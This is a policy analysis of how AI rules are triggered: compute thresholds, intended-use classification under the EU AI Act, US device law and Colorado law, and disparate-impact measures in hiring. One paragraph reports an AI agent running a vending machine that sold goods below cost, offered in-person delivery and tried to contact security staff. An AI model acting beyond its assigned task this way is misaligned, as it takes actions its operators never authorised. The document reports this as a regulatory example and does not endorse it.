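When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more compute reliably produced a more capable model. Several developments have since weakened the link between compute and capability.

Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that improvements in algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace has held, a developer can now use 10^24 FLOP to train a model roughly as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024.

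A fixed threshold therefore catches the first model with a dangerous ability more reliably than it catches later ones. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the scale of Grok 4. At the same pace of improvement, another developer could reproduce it below California's threshold about 21 months later, and below the EU's after a little over four years. Regulators would have that long to learn from the first models before the ability spread to developers they don't cover. Other techniques could shorten the period considerably.

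**Reinforcement learning.** Training a model to reason can greatly improve its abilities with relatively little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though o1-high also spent longer reasoning about each question. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and its model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

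Both the EU and California include reinforcement learning in the total, but they count every operation equally, even though some evidently add much more ability than others. If OpenAI's GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that it used less compute than its predecessor's pre-training.

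**Distillation** is a more serious gap, because the EU explicitly leaves the teacher model's training compute out of the student model's total. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could produce a student with 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's threshold. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, and the ratio may not hold for frontier models, but distillation is now common among them. Meta, for example, used a larger model to help train its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models.

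**Reward models and synthetic data.** OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the EU counts none of the compute used to train such models. It does count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this was about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Some newer uses of synthetic data are harder to classify. For example, the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had other models create practice environments for it, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

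**Computation after release.** Extra inference or access to software tools can make up for less training. *Beyond Training* uses illustrative numbers to describe an ability that needs 10^26 training FLOP if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes many attempts and reasons at length. A developer relying on this method could stay well below both thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos identified it as one of four ways around a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a small model into a larger one.

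These techniques are mostly ordinary engineering. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper and faster to run, and they add tools because customers want them. A threshold can therefore become less accurate even if nobody tries to evade it.

### Nobody checks the figures independently

Training compute is easy for developers to measure but much harder for outsiders to verify. Ansari found that the EU and US rules both depended on figures that developers reported themselves, and that no government had an independent technical means of checking them. Governments also could not be sure that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

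Companies that rent out computing power could help enforce a compute threshold. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one set of experiments, software could identify AI training from signals such as power use with 95% accuracy, though the customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything. A developer could also split a run between several providers, or use its own data centre, where no provider would have the records.

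Compute counts would be harder to falsify if chips recorded their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 7,000-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time this estimate allows.

Self-reporting is less of a problem for the very largest models. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers and employees would know about it. The figures that matter most to a regulator are those just below a threshold, where a modest error or omission decides whether the model is covered, and these are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

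### Is a rough filter good enough?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her argument, the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to what the threshold is meant to identify. They argue that large-scale discrimination or manipulation can come from many kinds of model. A small system built into critical infrastructure could do widespread damage, while a huge model that few institutions use might do little.

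Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The safeguards should then depend on how the test results compare with capability thresholds. A regulator could impose some precautions based on compute alone, but should lift them if they proved unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches the same conclusion and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

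Defenders point out that better measures, such as test results and user numbers, become available later. Compute is also hard to game in one sense, because a developer that cuts its training run to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model. But the loss may be slight if the planned run is only just over the threshold. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would need to use only 5% less data to avoid the EU's presumption.

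Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less about the facts than about how often the thresholds will miss a dangerous model. A miss matters because a developer below the threshold may not have to test its model at all, so the more precise second stage never begins. Misses seemed unlikely in 2024, when the best models were also those trained with the most compute, but they are more likely now as algorithms improve and distillation spreads. Epoch AI notes that frontier abilities will probably keep appearing first at the developers that spend the most on compute. Compute is therefore still a reasonable way to find the companies that will reach a new ability first, but not everyone who can reproduce it a few years later.

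It is also unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute produces a more dangerous model each year. Heim and Koessler point out reasons to raise it as well, since cheaper computing brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold, although this will cover more and more developers. If the aim is to supervise only the leading developers, the regulator should raise it and accept that abilities once found only in frontier models will become available without supervision.

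### Judging the developer instead of the model

One alternative is to base the trigger on the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. The regulator would no longer have to decide whether to count compute from a teacher model or a reward model, because the company's duties would cover all its work. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations to avoid disputes over how to define compute.

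A trigger of this kind works well for distillation inside one company. If a large developer trains a teacher with 10^26 FLOP and distils a student from it, the student comes from a covered company regardless of how much compute its own training used. The trigger does not cover an unrelated start-up that distils or fine-tunes a model whose weights anyone can download.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute, because companies already keep accounts and many must have them audited. Revenue alone would be a strange trigger for AI rules, since supermarkets and airlines also have revenues above $500 million. California avoids this by requiring both tests, but this means the revenue test can't bring in a developer that the compute test missed.

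The revenue test does limit one side effect of a fixed compute threshold. At the H100 speeds the Commission assumes, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million at $2 an hour. As that price falls, more small companies will be able to afford such a run. The $500 million test will exempt most of them from California's fuller duties, even if the legislature doesn't change the compute threshold.

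However, revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product has no revenue, but it can pay for an enormous training run. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales rose sharply in early 2027 wouldn't have the fuller duties until 2028. A spending trigger like the one in the original RAISE bill would cover both companies sooner. It would be harder to audit, since a company has to decide how to divide its computing bill among research, training and serving customers. It would also become less accurate as training became cheaper.

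Any cut-off gives companies some reason to stay below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". At present, the incentive to stay below them is fairly weak. A company with sales of $490 million would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety plan, when the maximum penalty for breaking the law is $1 million. The incentive would be stronger if crossing the threshold let a government block the company's next release.

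## How does a system's intended use decide which rules apply?

A trigger based on intended use can put the same model under strict rules in one product and almost none in another, whereas a compute threshold applies to the model in the same way however buyers use it. For example, a company might sell one language model as a writing aid, a tool that ranks CVs for employers, and a diagnostic aid that suggests what is wrong with a patient. These products could share every parameter, and therefore have the same training compute. The main difference between them would be what the company says they are for.

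### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, apply only to systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, achieve a suitable level of accuracy and make human oversight possible.

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers a system whose purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, so plenty of software used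 in schools and personnel departments is not covered. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider has to work this out before selling the system, so it can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how to decide which systems are high-risk. Keeping a human in charge doesn't change the classification. A CV screener is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule every ranking, because its purpose is still to help select people for jobs.

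Small differences in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. Software that rates the creditworthiness of companies from their accounts is not high-risk, but software that rates individuals is. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is not subject to the high-risk rules. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, the European Commission would classify it as high-risk because it influences who can get the job.

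### How a provider can exempt itself

The first of those job-description tools escapes through Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system even though its purpose is on the Annex III list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
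- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A check on whether a teacher has graded inconsistently is an example.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one, as a tool does when it finds the relevant legal provisions for an official.

The provider judges for itself whether a condition applies. There is no separate test of whether the system is actually dangerous, and the European Commission accepts that an exempt system may still pose some risk. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

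Two limits make the exemption harder to abuse. First, it is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability. That rules out almost any CV screener that scores applicants, as well as a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistency if it also evaluates the recruiters. Second, a provider can't exempt a screener by dividing it into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

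The provider of an exempt system must still write down why it is exempt before selling it, show this reasoning to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the registration duty but reduced the information a provider must supply. A regulator can therefore find the systems whose providers claimed an exemption, but will have more trouble finding those whose providers decided that Annex III did not cover them at all.

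### Later dates, and an advantage for older systems

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The same amending regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

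If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer's CV screener has no such deadline. The seller therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, which could discourage changes that would make the screener fairer. Two identical screeners, one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, would also be subject to different requirements despite having the same purpose.

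### What a maker claims: medical devices in the United States

American law has relied on intended use to trigger oversight for much longer. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from labels, advertisements and other statements, and can also consider the product's design and how the maker distributes it. The writing aid and the CV screener are not devices, even though they might do serious harm in other ways.

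Whether the diagnostic aid counts as a medical device depends on who will use it and how. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information without analysing medical images or signals. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one instead of relying mainly on the software. An aid that reads a doctor's notes and suggests possible conditions, with its reasons, might qualify. A version that reads X-rays or advises patients directly would not. The requirement about reasons is hard to apply to a language model, because the explanation it gives may not reflect how it reached the answer.

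Once software counts as a device, its intended use also affects which review it gets. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most in the lowest class need no review before sale, while those in the highest generally need approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many in the middle class reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, so a maker that claims a new use may lose this cheaper route. A separate procedure, De Novo, covers new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

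The resulting descriptions can be very narrow. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo procedure to authorise IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It did not cover other eye diseases, even though the same photographs can show them.

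### What a system does: Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's AI law of May 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, defined a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making it. Such decisions affect whether, or on what terms, people get things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance, education or health care. The law required developers and deployers of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact and tell people when using it to make such a decision.

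The list of decisions closely resembles Annex III, but the words "when deployed" shift the focus from the seller's description to the system's role in practice. The law excluded many everyday tools, including spell-checkers, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording may therefore differ from what companies must follow today, but it is still a useful contrast with the European approach.

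| Product | EU AI Act | US device law | Colorado's 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | Not high-risk, if the provider consistently excludes the listed uses | Not a device | Not high-risk, unless it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision |
| CV screener | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Not a device | High-risk if it is a substantial factor in hiring |
| Diagnostic aid | High-risk if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device, with duties from 2 August 2028 | A device, unless it meets the conditions for clinical decision support | Could be high-risk if it affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets care |

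### The seller writes the description

A regulator can apply a purpose-based trigger by reading a product's marketing materials, which is much cheaper than testing a model or checking how many chips trained it. The seller also knows before the first sale whether the rules apply. However, the seller can change whether they apply by rewriting those materials. A company that renames its diagnostic aid a "wellness companion" still has the same software, whereas a developer that reduces its training run to avoid a compute threshold usually ends up with a weaker model.

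WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, sold blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. In a July 2025 warning letter, the FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device despite the company's description. The case shows that a regulator can look past a company's description, at least when the product's function points strongly to one purpose, which a language model's function seldom does.

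European lawyers have disagreed about whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing its system as meant for something else, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call the question unsettled in *Regulating AI Agents* and welcome the European Commission's draft guidelines as a clarification. Under the draft, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. For example, a company couldn't rely on terms that ban using its writing aid for recruitment if it also published a customer's story about how the aid found the best applicant.

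This makes crude evasion harder, but the provider still controls the documents. A company that removes all mention of recruitment from its terms, examples and advertising has a good argument that its writing aid is not high-risk, even if it suspects that some customers will use it to rank applicants. The guidelines are only a draft, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

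The 2026 amendments to the product rules make it harder for manufacturers to rely on how they label their software. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a fault in a lift's software could open the doors between floors, the software would count even if the manufacturer described it as a way of shortening queues. The trigger still operates before anyone is hurt, but it depends on what could go wrong as well as on the intended use.

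### When buyers find another use

Even when a developer describes a system's intended use honestly, people may also start using it for something else. One example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that COMPAS was meant to help the state's Department of Corrections with decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and was not developed for sentencing. Judges were nevertheless seeing its scores at sentencing. The court allowed this to continue, provided that judges received warnings about the software's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence.

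Changing a system's intended use can affect how well it works as well as which rules apply. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a predictive model is very sensitive to the exact task its training data represent, and that some models have failed because people used them for a slightly different task. An assessment based on the original purpose may therefore reveal little about the new one.

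The three regimes differ in how they treat a system that is put to a new use. In the United States, doctors may generally use a device for purposes its maker never claimed, and under FDA rules since 2021, the maker's knowledge of this does not by itself create a new intended use. Under Colorado's 2024 definition, a system's classification depended on its new role. In the EU, a customer or anyone else who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider loses them.

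Suppose an office manager pastes 200 CVs into the writing aid and asks for the best ten. The employer could now be the legal provider of a high-risk AI system, with duties written for companies that build software. Neither the employer nor the regulator is likely to know this, because nothing has been sold or registered. The European Union has tried to help new providers by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. This requirement doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion can therefore keep the writing aid out of the high-risk category and also free the seller from having to help a customer who ignores it.

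The delay in such a case lasts until someone notices. Intended use triggers oversight early for uses that the seller foresees and admits to. For other uses, it may trigger oversight late or never, unless a regulator can see what customers are doing.

### General-purpose models and agents

Unlike the CV screener and COMPAS, which at least began with a definite task, a general-purpose model has none. Wang and colleagues point out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with computer code, and that each use brings its own problems. The stories may contain unsuitable content, the legal documents may contain invented facts or breach confidentiality, and the code may be insecure. A statement of purpose broad enough to cover all these uses would be almost no help in assessing risk.

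The Commission's draft treats a system's breadth of intended use as a reason for high-risk status. The seller of an all-purpose assistant must either accept the high-risk duties or exclude the listed high-risk uses throughout its documents. This rule is workable for a regulator, but it could cover many assistants that buyers use mostly to write emails. It also rewards sellers for adding exclusions, whether or not users follow them.

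AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, make the problem worse. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is on the market. A user might tell an agent sold for general office work to fill a vacancy, and the agent might then write the advertisement, search for candidates and produce a shortlist. The European Commission would assess linked actions like these together if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. But here the purpose appeared only when the user gave the instruction, long after the provider had classified the agent.

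An agent can also depart from its purpose without the customer deciding to use it for something else. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person and, when told it was a computer program, tried to contact the company's security staff. The losses were trivial, but no description of a shopkeeping program would have led a regulator to expect those actions, and a contract restricting what customers may do wouldn't have prevented them.

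### Does use predict harm better than technology?

Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose models are hard to classify, but where others conclude that the models should be regulated directly, they recommend rules that target uses and their effects. They would use technical proxies only where legislators have weighed the alternatives. Because general-purpose models share no purpose, their common features are mostly technical, such as size and training compute, and do not correspond to any particular harm. Rules based on these features would cover many systems but require little that addresses what could go wrong in any one of them.

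This seems right for many harms. An unfair job rejection depends on a hiring decision, and a small model can cause it as easily as a large one. The CV screener deserves more scrutiny than the writing aid, but both use the same underlying model and so fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Wang and colleagues would also consider everything besides the AI that leads to the harm, including how much weight an employer gives the ranking.

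The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. No seller intends its model to help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers, so the model's stated purpose will not include these uses. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. A model's capabilities are a better guide to these harms than its intended purpose, which is part of the case for separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

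The EU now looks beyond a system's stated purpose for one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with an innocent purpose if its design or abilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A company that sells a general image editor therefore can't defend itself by pointing to its description of the product. It has to test what the editor produces when someone asks for such images.

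## How does a measured disparity set off duties in discrimination law?

Under discrimination law, an employer may have to justify a CV screener that rejects one group of applicants much more often than another. This disparity is an outcome trigger. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the screener works or what its seller claimed it was for, but an outsider can establish the disparity without examining the model, provided someone has counted the applicants and rejections in each group.

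### From a disparity to a breach

American disparate-impact claims in employment rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first accepted such a claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that this did not excuse the requirements.

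Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, is hostile to the theory but sets out its three steps. Applied to a CV screener, they work like this:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. If the screener passes 60% of men and 45% of women, those figures would be the main evidence.
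2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It might show that people with high scores went on to do the job better.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. One candidate would be a version of the screener that ignores career breaks and predicts performance just as well.

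The disparity therefore starts an inquiry but doesn't settle it. An employer with a good justification and no better alternative can keep using the screener despite the gap. An employer that treats the gap as proof of discrimination may even break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the people who would have been promoted. A large gap in pass rates wasn't strong enough evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case, because the exam might have been a fair test of the job.

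At the first step, workers must also show more than an unbalanced workforce. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that relied on the different racial make-up of two groups of workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery. The workers had to identify the practice that caused the difference. Congress reversed another part of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement, except that a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements. This exception could help someone challenging a model that combines hundreds of factors into a single score.

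EU law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's directives set no numerical threshold, and the words "would put" allow a claim before anyone has compiled statistics. Once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must justify the practice, including by showing that no less harmful practice would achieve the aim. In the United States, the applicant must prove that a less harmful alternative exists. European applicants can struggle to get the facts they need. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose any information could count against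 the employer.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies use a numerical threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four of them adopted in 1978. An employer calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

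The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does, by measuring how easily chance could have produced the gap. For two groups, a common version is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. American courts have often looked for a z value of at least two or three.

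If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The combined selection rate is 105 out of 200, or 0.525, which makes the denominator of the z formula about 0.071. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.071 gives a z of about 2.1. Both methods therefore flag this disparity, but they disagree in the other two cases.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
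|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | No | Yes |

The second case has the lowest ratio and the weakest evidence. If the employer had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83. With ten applicants in each group and a true selection rate of 50% for both, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time by chance. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

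In the third case, the gap is almost impossible to explain by chance, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Yet the employer comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. This case is typical of widely used software, which can process more applicants in a week than a personnel department once saw in years. At that scale, however, the significance test flags even gaps that few people would call serious, such as 50% against 48.5% with 10,000 people in each group.

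The guidelines use the four-fifths threshold as a default for deciding where to look. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. In its May 2023 document *Title VII and AI*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, discussed how these existing rules may apply to AI selection tools. It removed the document from its website in January 2025.

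### Who to count, and when

The result also depends on choices that an employer makes before doing any arithmetic.

Whether a check finds a disparity can depend on which groups it compares. Suppose a screener passes 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women, with 100 applicants in each group. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants all pass at a rate of 50%, so a check by sex or by race alone finds a pass-rate ratio of 1. A check by sex and race together finds that Black women and white men pass at 0.67 times the rate of the other two groups.

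The size of a disparity can depend on the stage at which it is measured. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screener passes 500 men and 350 women. The women's pass rate is 0.70 times the men's. Interviewers then hire 50 of the men and 42 of the women, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.84. Federal agencies generally look at the whole process first, although under the Code of Federal Regulations they can examine individual components in some circumstances. Women rejected by the screener can still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test along the way.

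**Applicant pool.** Suppose an employer hires half of its 100 Black applicants and half of its white applicants. It then runs a recruitment drive that attracts 100 more Black applicants, many of them less experienced, and hires 70 of the 200. The ratio of its Black hiring rate to its white hiring rate falls from 1 to 0.70, even though it hires 20 more Black applicants than before. An advertisement that discouraged Black candidates from applying could have the reverse effect. The guidelines mention both possibilities, but an agency can allow for them only if it knows about the recruiting.

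The size of a measured disparity also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A screener that passes 98% of men and 96% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

### New York City's attempt to make employers measure

A disparity can't trigger a duty until somebody calculates it, which New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is meant to ensure. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors calculate impact ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category and for combinations of the two, which would reveal the problem in the first example above.

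The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But rejected applicants could use the published figure in the first step of a Title VII claim.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether employers were publishing any audits or notices. 155 student investigators looked for those of 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, the researchers sampled employers at random from a list that included companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates and leading internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its listings on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

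They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit students, and only 267 had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction when a student looked. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found only 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Surveys suggest that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, though not necessarily for jobs in New York or in ways that the law covers.

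The study's title refers to the impossibility of telling how many of the missing audits are violations. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then publish nothing. Unlike a provider claiming an exemption from the EU's high-risk rules, the employer doesn't have to register or explain that decision. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses it lightly or is breaking the law.

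This discretion also affects which results become public. Nearly all of the audits in *Null Compliance* reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

The city's enforcement did little to change this. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* notes that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. But applicants who don't know that a tool screened them can't complain about it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA, and the department has since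 promised to be more proactive.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), which could add up to a serious sum for an employer that expected the city to find its violations. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### The federal retreat

While New York was struggling to get disparities measured, the federal government was giving up enforcement based on them. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected disparate-impact liability and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That December the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, which cover organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title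 VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools in July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases too, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively forced companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

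The most important change for hiring came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published timetable, summarised by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The four-fifths rule remains in the federal code until a final rule removes it.

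The EEOC may also lose some of its data. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Companies with at least 100 employees have filed these reports since 1966, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Critics of the proposal replied that the agency would lose a way to find patterns of discrimination. The EEOC has used the reports to set priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

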